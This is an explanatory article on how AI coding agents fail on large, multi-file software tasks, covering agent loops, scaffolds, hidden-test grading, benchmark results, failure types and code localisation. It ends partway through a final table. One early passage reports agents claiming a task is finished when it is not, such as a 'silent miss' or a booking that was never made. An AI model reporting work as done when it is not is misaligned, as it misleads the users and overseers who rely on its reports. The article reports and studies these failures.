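# Where AI coding agents fail on long, multi-file software development

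## How a coding agent works on a codebase and how its work is graded

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. A person gives it a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report or a feature description, and the agent changes the code on its own, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The technology is young. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of thirteen open-source agents, the oldest of which came out in June 2023. Agents now finish many single, well-specified tasks without help, but they fail much more often when one job spans dozens of files or when requests arrive in a long series, each building on the last.

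### A codebase and a change to it

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which is a folder of files and the history of every change to them. A module is a file or group of files that does one job. Its interface is the part that other code may use: the names of its functions, the values they take and the values they return. Other code relies on this interface and can ignore how the module works internally.

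In a hypothetical C++ program for a small bookshop, one file defines an order record with three fields: customer, title and price. Three other files use the record. The checkout file creates an order when a customer pays, the storage file writes orders to disk and reads them back, and the invoice file prints the bill. The shop has always sold in euros and now wants to sell in other currencies, so the record needs a fourth field for the currency, and all three files have to handle it.

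A C++ program must be built before it can run. The compiler translates each source file into machine code and rejects any file that breaks the rules of the language, for example by supplying three values where the record now requires four. The linker then joins the translated files into one program and matches every function call to its definition. Most programs also have dependencies, which are pieces of code that other people wrote and published, and the build must find a suitable version of each. The invoice file might use one to format sums of money. Python has no separate linking step, but a Python file that imports a nonexistent name stops as soon as it loads, which has much the same effect.

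If the agent adds the currency field and updates checkout and invoice but overlooks storage, the compiler stops at storage, which still creates orders from three values. This build error prevents the whole program from running, including the correct invoice code. The build would also fail, one step later at linking, if the agent called a function named currencySymbol that no file defines or used a money library that wasn't installed.

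A missing implementation can get through the build. If the agent writes currencySymbol as a function that always returns an empty string, everything compiles and links, but the shop prints bills with no currency symbol next to the price.

Integration failures are harder to see because no part is missing. For example, the checkout file might store the currency as "USD" while the invoice file checks for "usd" and defaults to euros for anything else. Each file looks correct on its own and would pass its own tests. The error appears only when an order goes through both.

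An agent can easily cause a regression, a change that breaks something that worked before, when it edits storage code. For example, the repaired code may require four values on each line of a saved file, but last year's files have three. The program then handles new orders but can no longer load old ones.

### One run, from request to submission

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and most other coding agents work similarly. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program executes each tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a final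 message.

To add a currency field in the bookshop example, the agent first searches the code, perhaps for every line that contains the word "Order". Finding the files and functions that a change must touch is called localisation. The agent reads the files it found, edits them, typically by replacing one exact stretch of text with another, and builds the project. If the compiler reports an error in the storage code, the error message goes into the prompt so that the next edit can fix it. Once the build succeeds, the agent runs the project's tests, perhaps adds some of its own, fixes the faults they expose and submits its changes.

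The basic loop doesn't enforce that order. The model picks each action and can submit without having built anything. Some agents leave the model less choice. In Aider, one of the thirteen agents Rombaut examines, the program itself runs the configured checks and tests after an edit and sends any errors back to the model, up to a fixed number of rounds.

A run ends when the model gives a completion signal, which is only its own statement that it has finished, or when it uses up its budget of steps, time or money. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory, the full record of what an agent did and saw, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The equivalent in software is a silent miss, in which the agent reports a request as done but the code fails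 tests that the agent never saw.

A model's context window limits the number of tokens (word fragments) that one call can take in and produce. The whole history of the run goes back into the prompt at each step, and Bolin notes that a run with hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex then compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter list of items. If a detail is lost, the agent may have to open the file again to recover it, and it may have no sign that the detail is missing. The codebase itself is usually too large to load whole, so the agent works from the fragments it selects. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from twelve popular Python projects, and the average task's codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.

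### The model and the scaffold

The model only produces text. The program around it, called a scaffold or harness, opens files, runs the compiler and decides when to stop. In Rombaut's comparison, scaffolds ranged from having no tools to offering 37 kinds of action. In Aider, which has none, the user picks the files and the model answers with edits. Every scaffold in the comparison that lets the model choose its own actions supports reading, searching, editing and executing code.

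A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and the same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold. Studies differ on how much the scaffold matters. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, concluded that on small Python tasks it mattered as much as the model, and noted that some models often failed to call the tools they had. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoLBench*, ran the same models through five scaffolds on far larger tasks and found that the model mattered more. They measured the share of each proposal's sections that an agent completed, then compared the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which averaged 62% across models in the same scaffold and 24% across scaffolds with the same model. This comparison is better controlled because it tests four models in all five scaffolds, but those models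 completed so few sections that small absolute differences can change the relative spread substantially.

### Grading by hidden tests

Most benchmarks for coding agents use tests to grade the work, following a method that Jimenez and colleagues set out in 2023. They collected pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that maintainers had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. The human developers' code change became the reference patch. Running the tests before and after applying that patch identifies two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the change, so they check for the new behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, so they catch regressions. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the agent doesn't see these tests, and a task counts as resolved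 only if all of them pass.

For the bookshop, a fail-to-pass test might create an order in dollars, save it, reload it, print the bill and look for the dollar sign. This test would not compile on the old code, which has no currency field, but it still qualifies because Peng and colleagues require a test to "fail or error" before the change. A pass-to-pass test might load a file from last year and check the total. The agent can run the repository's existing tests and write new ones, but it cannot see the tests used to grade it.

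Hidden tests sometimes accept faulty code and sometimes reject correct code. One task asked the agent to make pyreverse, a diagram tool, use Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description. A correct solution with a different function name fails on import, which looks the same as a build error by the agent. The example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced details that the task had left open, and in another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task had not requested. Because the audited tasks were ones a model had struggled with, these shares will overstate the problem for the benchmark as a whole.

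Other tests are too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of a harder benchmark called SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was low coverage, meaning the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete change can pass.

Code can also pass a fair test and still not be good enough to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 changes by agents without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, some for poor style and some for faults the tests had missed. That estimate is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human changes that their projects had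 merged. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments.

Peng and colleagues reduce the first of these problems by writing fail-to-pass tests only against public interfaces, so a solution with a different internal structure can still pass.

### Resolved rate, completion score and pass@1

The resolved rate is the share of tasks in which every required test passes. It gives no credit for partial work, which matters little for a five-line fix and a great deal for a job with many parts. The completion score fills the gap, here in the form used by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoadmapBench*, a benchmark of large version upgrades. Divide a task into K parts. Part k has a weight w, which reflects how much work it takes, and a result r, which is 1 if the part passes its tests and 0 if it does not. The score of the task is

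s = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

and over N tasks

completion score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

resolved rate = (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

Say the currency change has five parts: the record holds a currency (weight 1), checkout sets it (2), invoice prints it (2), the program rejects unknown currency codes (2), and storage saves and reloads it (3). An agent gets everything right except storage. Its completion score for the task is (1 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, and the task counts as unresolved. If the agent completes a second task in full, its average completion score is 0.85 and its resolved rate is 50%.

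The resolved rate falls further below the completion score as tasks grow. If every part had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, an agent would finish all five parts of a task 59% of the time and all twelve parts of a larger one only 28% of the time, while its average completion score would be 0.9 on both. Real parts are not independent, since one build error can make them all fail, but a low resolved rate on large tasks still does not by itself mean that most of the work was bad.

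An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and evaluators estimate it by running a task several times and taking the share of successes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability p and independent attempts, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.75, at least one of three attempts succeeds 98% of the time, but all three succeed only 42% of the time, so a best-of-several figure can overstate how well an agent will do for a user who runs it once. Long tasks are expensive to repeat, and both Xu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task. With one attempt per task, the resolved rate is a rough estimate of average pass@1. On 100 tasks with a true rate of 30%, its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a gap of two or three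 points is little evidence that one agent is better than another.

### The older yardstick

For years the usual measure of a coding agent was its resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected in 2024 with the help of 93 software developers. It is a poor measure of performance on long jobs, mainly because its tasks are so small. Brand and Denain report that 87% of them are bug fixes. The reference patch averages 5 changed lines for fixes the developers estimated would take under 15 minutes, 14 lines for those of up to an hour, and 50 for those of one to four hours. Peng and colleagues, who count every line in the pull request, get an average of 38 lines across 2.6 files. By the same count their own tasks average 5,499 lines across 65 files, and the median in RoadmapBench is about 3,700 lines. A patch of a few dozen lines seldom involves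 three files that must be consistent with one another, so most of what can go wrong in the bookshop example rarely arises. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, citing the faulty tests and evidence that every model it probed had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training.

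## The kinds of failure and how they change with model strength

Xu and colleagues published RoadmapBench in May 2026. Its tasks are large enough for every fault in the bookshop example to occur. Each of the 115 tasks starts from one release of a real open-source project and gives the agent a written roadmap of what the next release must do. The tasks come from 17 projects in Python, TypeScript, C++, Go and Rust. The median upgrade changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files and has five parts, each with its own tests. Xu and colleagues sorted 3,603 failed parts by cause, so we can compare how strong and weak models fail as well as how often.

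### Building the tasks

In one task, the agent must upgrade Optuna, a library that searches for good settings for machine-learning models, from version 3.6 to version 4.0. The two releases are 164 days apart and differ by 7,794 lines in 164 files. One part of the roadmap moves the storage code to a new public location and renames its classes, while the old names must keep working and print a warning. Another part makes the library skip trials that break the user's constraints when it picks the best trial. The roadmap specifies names, parameters, default values and exceptions but leaves the method to the agent. This avoids a common fault in SWE-bench Verified, where agents had to guess which names the hidden tests imported.

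Xu and colleagues chose projects whose release notes explain the changes in prose, and kept pairs of consecutive releases that differ by at least 500 lines. They deleted later versions from the project history and blocked access to the original repository. Agents of three strengths then attempted every task, and reviewers decided whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. Faulty tasks had obscured much of the gap between stronger and weaker models. After the team repaired 45 tasks, the resolved rate of Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model from Anthropic, rose from 19.1% to 30.4%, while that of the weaker Kimi-K2.5 rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%.

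That gap may be exaggerated because, in the last step of selection, Xu and colleagues accepted only tasks on which models of different strengths got distinguishable scores. The upgrades are also public, some since 2017, so models may have seen the finished code in training, which would make their scores too high.

### Completing every part

Xu and colleagues ran thirteen models in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, with a two-hour limit per task. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, with a resolved rate of 39.1% and a completion score of 0.692. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro came last, with 5.2% and 0.177.

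If a task had five parts and each passed independently with probability 0.692, the agent would complete all five with probability 0.692⁵, or about 16%, but Opus 4.7 resolved 39%. The table shows the same calculation for six of the models. Its last column gives the average completion score on the tasks a model did not resolve, which is (completion score − resolved rate) / (1 − resolved rate).

| Model | Completion score | Resolved if five parts were independent | Actually resolved | Completion on unresolved tasks |
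|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.692 | 16% | 39.1% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.627 | 10% | 32.2% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.497 | 3% | 29.6% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.486 | 3% | 18.3% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.439 | 2% | 20.9% | 0.29 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.177 | under 1% | 5.2% | 0.13 |

The calculation is rough because the completion score weights parts by the work they take, and tasks have between three and twelve parts. These approximations can't account for the difference. Since the median is five parts, the resolved rate predicted under independence would be highest if half the tasks had three parts and half had five. Even then, it would be only about 25% for Opus 4.7.

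Failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks, and some kinds of project are harder than others. Opus 4.7 resolved 64% of upgrades to user-interface toolkits but only 31% of upgrades to machine-learning and data libraries. A single mistake, such as a build error, can also make several parts of a task fail at once.

Clustering explains why two models with nearly the same completion score can finish very different numbers of tasks. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both score just under 0.5, but GPT-5.4 resolved 34 tasks and DeepSeek 21. When GPT-5.4 failed to finish a task, it left more undone than DeepSeek did. A user who needs finished work would prefer GPT-5.4, while one who plans to complete the work by hand might find the two about equally useful.

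On jobs with more parts, much stronger models also pass most individual tests but often fail to deliver a fully working product. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents built 17 web products for the coding platform Replit through 241 successive feature requests. A second agent then tested each finished product in a browser, following 544 test plans in all, or 32 per product on average. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. If failures were independent, a 98% pass rate on 32 plans would produce a fully working product in 52% of builds, so failures seem to cluster here too, although the 98% and 65% may come from different models.

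The same multiplication can make progress look sudden. Over three releases of one model family, Catasta found that pass@1 on the benchmark's public products rose from 3% to 53%. For a product with 32 independent plans, raising the pass rate on each plan from 90% to 98% would produce almost exactly that rise.

### The effect of size

On RoadmapBench, models resolved a smaller share of tasks as the number of changed files grew, and the drop was larger for weaker models. Between the upgrades with the fewest changed files and those with the most, Claude fell from 48% to 19% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 43% to 8%. When size is measured in changed lines, both resolved about 41% of tasks under 1,000 lines and very few above 10,000, but Gemini fell behind Claude on upgrades in between. Kimi-K2.5 resolved no tasks with seven or more parts, while Claude resolved 15% of them.

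These curves compare different projects, so they don't isolate the effect of size. Opus 4.7 did best on the user-interface toolkits, even though that group includes Fyne, whose median upgrade is by far the largest in the benchmark, changing 20,339 lines in 876 files. Xu and colleagues note that generated code inflates the file counts of some Go and Rust tasks. Generated code takes an agent much less work than the same number of lines of new logic.

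Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Nexus*, varied task size more directly, and with somewhat newer models. They ran a project's tests, recorded which functions each test file used, and deleted the bodies of those functions. The agent had to rewrite the functions from a description of their behaviour. The researchers made larger tasks by combining several test files from the same project, and the same test file could appear in tasks of different sizes. They produced 600 tasks in six languages, with a median of 433 changed lines in ten files.

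Twelve models resolved an average of 55% of easy tasks, 20% of medium ones and 7% of hard ones. A hard task has at least seven test files or 1,000 changed lines. Between easy and hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80% to 17%, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest model, fell from 38% to zero. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the average on hard tasks only to 10%, so bad luck on a single run explains little of the drop.

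Yu and colleagues also scored partial work, weighting each test by the length of the code it covers. This score also fell, from 69% on easy tasks to 50% and then 28% on harder ones. Larger tasks must therefore make each part less likely to succeed, since the partial score would have stayed about level if the only difficulty were that more parts have to succeed together. The study doesn't separate the possible causes: the functions may be longer or more entangled, one fault may break many tests, or the agent may run short of its 200 turns.

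Newer models still differ in how well they handle larger and stricter tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is the October update of a benchmark in which open-source maintainers write the grading criteria. Its reference solutions touch 67% more files and 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, keeping about five-sixths of its score. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, keeping just over half, and Kimi K3 kept two-fifths. The new version also has 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to score at all, so these results don't show how much of the drop is due to the larger tasks.

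### Single features and whole upgrades

Building a single, well-specified feature falls between the small bug fixes of SWE-bench Verified and a version upgrade. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an early test of this kind, with 200 Python tasks. The agent receives a description of the feature and the required interface, then builds the feature either inside an existing codebase or from scratch. The reference solutions are roughly 790 lines long.

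DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, is a more recent test of about the same size, with reference solutions that average 668 lines. It has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects, so models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Hand-written checks grade what the program does, regardless of its internal design. ProPakistani's *New benchmark ends competition among leading AI models* (2026) reported May scores of 70% for GPT-5.5, 56% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.7.

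GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are also among the models on RoadmapBench, where they resolved 30% and 39% of tasks. A typical task there is an upgrade of about 3,700 lines in five parts. Each part is about 740 lines, close to the size of a DeepSWE task. GPT-5.4 passed 55% of the parts and 56% of the DeepSWE tasks, so for this model one part of an upgrade was about as hard as a standalone feature. Opus 4.7 did better on the parts, at 70%. The two benchmarks use different scaffolds, and RoadmapBench specifies the interfaces while DeepSWE's prompts are brief, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* points out. Still, GPT-5.4's similar scores suggest that models resolve few upgrades mainly because they must get several feature-sized parts right in the same run.

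This comparison is fairer than the one Xu and colleagues make between 39% on RoadmapBench and scores above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are far smaller.

Stronger models had improved results on single change requests by November 2026, but the results were still unreliable. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tested seven models on 100 multi-file requests in unfamiliar projects, with a median of 471 changed lines. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the requests, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose all 100 requests because they were hard for current models, so models would do better on everyday requests.

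Agents' success depends on the type of work as well as its size. Xu and colleagues found that agents passed 64% of the parts that fixed a bug but only 36% of those that created a new component. A bug fix starts from code that already has a structure, whereas an agent creating a new component has to design the structure and connect other files to it. The gap between models was widest on new components and added features, where Claude passed more than half of the parts and Seed-2.0-Pro passed fewer than a quarter.

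### More steps and different scaffolds

On RoadmapBench, most models resolved few additional tasks after their first 200 steps, and only Opus 4.7 kept improving noticeably. This does not establish whether letting agents run longer would help them finish more work, because Xu and colleagues analyzed completed runs and did not compare different step limits. Gains would shrink after step 200 in any case, because few runs lasted that long. The average run lasted between 40 and 171 steps, depending on the model.

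The failure records are better evidence that budget limits seldom caused failures. Only 0.5% of the failed parts failed because the agent ran out of steps, time or memory. In nearly all the others, the agent submitted wrong or incomplete work, or gave up. Pigott likewise found little relation between steps and scores, with median steps per run ranging from 33 to 166.

The scaffold affected weaker models more. Xu and colleagues reran eleven of the thirteen models in Terminus 2, a plainer scaffold in which the model sends several commands at once in a structured reply. The two Claude models' scores changed by less than one percentage point. The other nine changed by 3.6 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 18.3% to 10.4%. OpenHands offers separate tools with named arguments, which makes it easier to form a valid command. Four models still scored higher in Terminus 2, including Qwen3.6-Plus,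 which rose from 12.2% to 16.5%. The smaller differences could be due to chance.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a similar pattern among OpenAI's models on a different benchmark. GPT-5 did 25% better in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than in Terminus 2, while the later GPT-5.4 did only 4% better.

A strong model's results can also depend on the scaffold. In the study by Yu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 37.8% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 29.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. That eight-point gap is as large as any in RoadmapBench. The Claude models performed consistently across OpenHands and Terminus 2, but that may not hold for other scaffolds.

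### Five types of failure

To find out why parts failed, Xu and colleagues gave the test output and the roadmap to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also inspect the agent's code. It assigned each failed part to one of five failure types.

Implementation errors, where the code exists and builds but does the wrong thing, made up 39% of the failures. For example, Kimi-K2.5 wrote a function to measure how unequal the numbers in each row of a table are, but left a factor out of the final formula. The function returned 0.125 instead of 0.5, yet six of the seven tests passed. Implementation errors also include integration failures, such as when one function never passes a setting on to the next. Xu and colleagues call these wiring errors, and they accounted for 7% of all failed parts.

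Build errors made up 28% of the failures. While upgrading Falcon, a Python web framework, GPT-5.4 wrote one import that referred to a module before Python had finished loading it. This stopped the whole framework from loading, so all five parts of the task failed.

Another 23% were missing implementations. For example, Seed-2.0-Pro had to add a new search strategy to Optuna but left only a comment saying that someone should add one. In about two-fifths of the missing implementations, the agent had written the main feature but skipped some of its requirements.

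Interface mismatches, at 6%, are cases where the code exists but other code can't reach it the way the roadmap specifies. Qwen3.6-Plus wrote the testing tools for another Falcon upgrade in a new file but never made them available under the module name in the roadmap.

The remaining 4% were agent failures, in which the agent gave up or ran out of budget. In one 249-step run, Claude Opus 4.6 only rearranged folders and counted files, and wrote none of the seven features.

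The share of each kind of failure changed with the strength of the model. Implementation errors made up 58% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6, 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17% for Seed-2.0-Pro. Build errors made up 38% of failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for Seed-2.0-Pro, and another 31% of Seed-2.0-Pro's failures were missing implementations. Xu and colleagues conclude that weak models struggle to produce complete code that builds, while strong models struggle to make the code behave correctly.

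### From shares to rates

Those percentages are shares of each model's failures, and a share can rise while the thing it counts becomes rarer. Opus 4.6 failed 36% of its parts and Seed-2.0-Pro 83%, so one percentage point of share stands for very different amounts of broken code. Multiplying each share by the model's overall failure rate gives the approximate percentage of all parts that failed in that way:

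rate of a failure type = share of failures × (1 − pass rate)

| Model | Passed | Build error | Missing | Implementation error | Other | Wrong among parts that could be tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 1% | 9% | 17% | 4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 6% | 6% | 21% | 4% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 12% | 16% | 12% | 6% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% | 11% | 8% | 25% | 5% | 33% |
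| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 21% | 9% | 18% | 6% | 29% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 17% | 34% | 26% | 14% | 9% | 46% |

These rates are accurate to within a few percentage points at best. All models faced the same tasks, but dividing each model's count of failed parts by its failure rate gives totals ranging from about 440 to 580 parts. The counts and pass rates therefore can't cover exactly the same parts for every model.

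Build errors fall from 34% of parts with the weakest model to 1% with the strongest. Implementation errors show no such trend, affecting 14% of Seed's parts, 18% of Gemini's and 17% of Opus 4.7's. They are the main failure in strong models mostly because the other failures have become rare.

Part of the shift occurs because a build error hides whatever else is wrong. If the bookshop program doesn't compile, the part is labelled a build error, even if the invoice code also mishandles "usd". Suppose a model fails to build 40% of its parts and gets the behaviour wrong in 30% of those that build. Of every 100 parts, 58 fail, 40 of them with build errors, so build errors are 69% of failures and implementation errors are 31%. If a later version fails to build only 5% of its parts but still gets the behaviour wrong in 30% of those that build, implementation errors rise to 85% of its failures.

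The last column of the table corrects for this by leaving out parts with build errors, missing code or other failures. Of the remaining parts, which either passed or had an implementation error, it gives the percentage that behaved wrongly: 46% for Seed and 19% for Opus 4.7. Stronger models are therefore also better at getting the behaviour right, which the shares alone don't show. The true gap is probably wider, since the parts Seed managed to write and build were likely the easier ones.

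Counting failed parts also exaggerates the number of separate build mistakes. More than half of the build errors were cascades, in which one fault in shared code broke several parts and could disable a lot of working code. For Gemini, cascades were about 22% of all failures. Without them, its build errors drop to roughly a fifth of the remaining failures and its implementation errors rise to more than two-fifths.

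The labels are uncertain. Xu and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and agreed with 88%, which is consistent with a true rate of about 76% to 94%. Fifty labels across thirteen models is about four per model, too few to tell whether the classifier was equally accurate for strong and weak models. Errors of that size could reverse small differences in the table, but they are unlikely to explain the fall in build errors from 34% to 1%.

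Missing implementations follow model strength less closely. GPT-5.4 left more parts undone than DeepSeek or Gemini, both weaker overall, and sometimes explored the code at length without starting to write. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, parts that failed from build errors fell from 25 to 5, but missing implementations rose from 26 to 40.

Later models still leave work undone. Lv (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, tested eleven combinations of model and scaffold on 43 feature requests for established business software. Incomplete implementation and missing integration were the main obstacles. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, delivered everything requested in six of the 43 tasks (14%).

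Code can also build and pass existing tests but fail to make the requested change. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) had agents take over projects partway through and, in one version of the experiment, gave them a correct statement of the requirements. In that version, the agents' code built in 96.4% of runs and passed the tests for existing behaviour in 91.0%, but it passed the tests for the requested change in only 9.0%.

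## Finding all the code that must change

The bookshop program has only four files, so an agent can read them all before it adds a currency. In a project with millions of lines, an agent has to choose which files to read, and it can easily miss code that the change affects.

### How an agent searches a codebase

Most coding agents search with the command-line tools that programmers use. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about codebases by listing folders, searching for keywords and reading selected parts of files.

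For the currency change, an agent can find the checkout, invoice and storage code through file names and a text search for "Order". The search may also return a sortOrder setting that arranges the catalogue, and it misses any code that uses "sale" to mean an order.

The agent can then follow the connections between files. A file that imports the order record probably handles orders. If the agent plans to change a function, it can search for the function's name to find its callers, which may have callers of their own.

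The agent then reads the functions it has found, often a few dozen lines at a time. According to *RepoNav* (2026), finding the right function in a file is harder than finding the right file, because the agent has to compare several plausible functions. Shell commands return raw code, so the agent has to infer the structure itself, and many search tools return a flat list of snippets.

Finally, the agent has to decide what the change affects, and searching may not help. Suppose the bookshop has an end-of-day report that adds up a list of prices. Once some of those prices are in dollars, the total is meaningless. But the report's code never mentions orders and still compiles, so neither a search for "Order" nor the compiler will find the problem. The agent has to realise that adding prices together is no longer safe.

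### Precision and recall

Researchers usually check an agent's search against the reference patch. Let R be the number of files the reference patch changes, A the number the agent changes, and C the number that appear in both sets. Then

precision = C / A

recall = C / R

If the reference patch changes 65 files and the agent changes 50, including 36 of those 65, the agent's precision is 36/50 = 72% and its recall is 36/65 = 55%. The agent has changed 14 files that the developers left alone and missed 29 that they changed.

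Neither recall nor precision means much alone. An agent that edited every file in the project would have 100% recall but near-zero precision, and one that edited only a single correct file would have 100% precision but 1.5% recall. Dividing recall by precision gives A/R, the size of the agent's selection relative to the reference. In the example above, it is 77%. The same formulas work for functions or lines of code, and for files that the agent only opened.

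The reference patch is one solution among several, so low recall doesn't always mean the agent missed something. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei et al., 2025) compared three agents' patches with the reference patches on two sets of small bug fixes. Of the patches that passed the tests, 92–97% changed every file in the reference patch, but only 21–34% changed every function in it. File recall is therefore a better guide than function recall, at least for small fixes. Of the patches that failed, 59–81% also changed all those files, so on tasks this small most failures had a cause other than missing a file.

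### Large systems and abstract requests

In September 2026, Peng and colleagues tested localisation on a far larger scale with LoLBench. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an enhancement proposal, a document in which an open-source community describes a substantial change before implementing it. One of them, Python Enhancement Proposal 617, asks for a new parser in CPython, the standard implementation of Python. A parser works out the grammatical structure of a program's text. The proposal explains the design, but the implementer must still work out how the new parser connects to the rest of CPython. The agent gets the proposal and the code from before the change, and has six hours to work without internet access.

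The proposals average about 5,000 words and come from 29 software systems, including Kubernetes, Apache Kafka and OpenJDK. These systems average 2.4 million lines of code. The reference patches change 65 files on average, with a median of 39. The proposals give an agent few names to search for. They mention only 7.3% of the classes (units that bundle data with functions) that the reference patch changes, compared with 38.7% for the task descriptions in FeatureBench.

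Peng and colleagues paired six models with five scaffolds and could run 28 of the 30 combinations. The median combination resolved 2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, resolving 14% both in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source scaffold. In Claude Code, it passed 52.7% of the fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the change and should pass after it. It completed only 26.3% of the proposals' sections, because a section counts only if all its tests pass.

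The agents spent 60% of their turns (replies from the model) on localisation, or looking for code, while writing a first version, and 44% while making repairs after a failed check. The table shows how well they searched. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring agent to the highest. Each agent's score is an average over tasks, so a task with ten files counts as much as one with 200. The scores exclude files that the reference patch creates, since those don't exist yet when the agent searches.

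| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Files inspected | 16–36% | 46–86% |
| Functions inspected | 7–19% | 32–83% |
| Files modified | 65–80% | 37–65% |
| Functions modified | 54–66% | 21–53% |

Even the agent with the best recall modified only 65% of the relevant files, though most of the files that agents changed were relevant. Better search would not have fixed all of these omissions, because agents also opened relevant files without editing them. The highest recall for inspected files was 86%. The figures for modified code exclude GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode, which often ran out of time before submitting anything.

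Peng and colleagues gave each failed task one unit of blame and divided it among the errors they detected in the agent's trajectory. Localisation errors received the most, at 30.9 units per agent on average, followed by code editing errors at 25.3. Nearly all the localisation blame, 30.0 units, came from solutions that changed some of the affected files but missed others, and agents seldom worked in entirely the wrong place.

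The label is weaker evidence of poor searching than it seems, because it is given to solutions that edit only some of the files in the reference patch. When the patch changes 65 files, almost any unfinished solution fits, including one from an agent that knew about the other files but stopped early. The label therefore largely restates that recall was low and doesn't explain why.

The blame assigned to localisation also differs little between strong and weak models. In Claude Code, localisation received 25 units of blame for Opus 5 and between 24 and 28 for the four other models, although Opus 5 resolved 14 tasks and the others between none and four. In Codex the figure was higher for every model, between 36 and 42. Part of that difference may come from the method, which divides exactly one unit of blame among the errors in each failed task. Agents in Codex received less blame for misreading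 the request or planning badly, which left more for the other errors.

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates failures in which the agent didn't know about necessary work from those in which it knew but didn't do it. Each of the 120 tasks requires changes in at least two repositories. Depending on the agent, 21–38% of failures occurred because the agent didn't recognise that a repository needed changing. In one case, the request covered the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a library, and GPT-5.6 Sol changed only the Go version. For six of the seven agents, another 1–9% of failures involved work that the agent had identified but never delivered. For the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was 52%, because it often kept investigating without writing the change.

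In most of the remaining agents' failures, the agent had edited every necessary repository. Overlooked code is therefore a common cause of failure in this study, but not the main one. However, a repository contains many files, so an agent can edit the right repository and still miss half the files that matter.

### What happens when agents get a map

Peng and colleagues also tested how much agents improve when they have less to work out for themselves. They supplemented each proposal with the reference solution's file tree, which shows how the code is laid out, and a specification of its interfaces. Three agents then attempted all 100 tasks again.

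| Agent | Tasks resolved | Sections completed | Fail-to-pass tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% → 34% | 26% → 43% | 53% → 73% |
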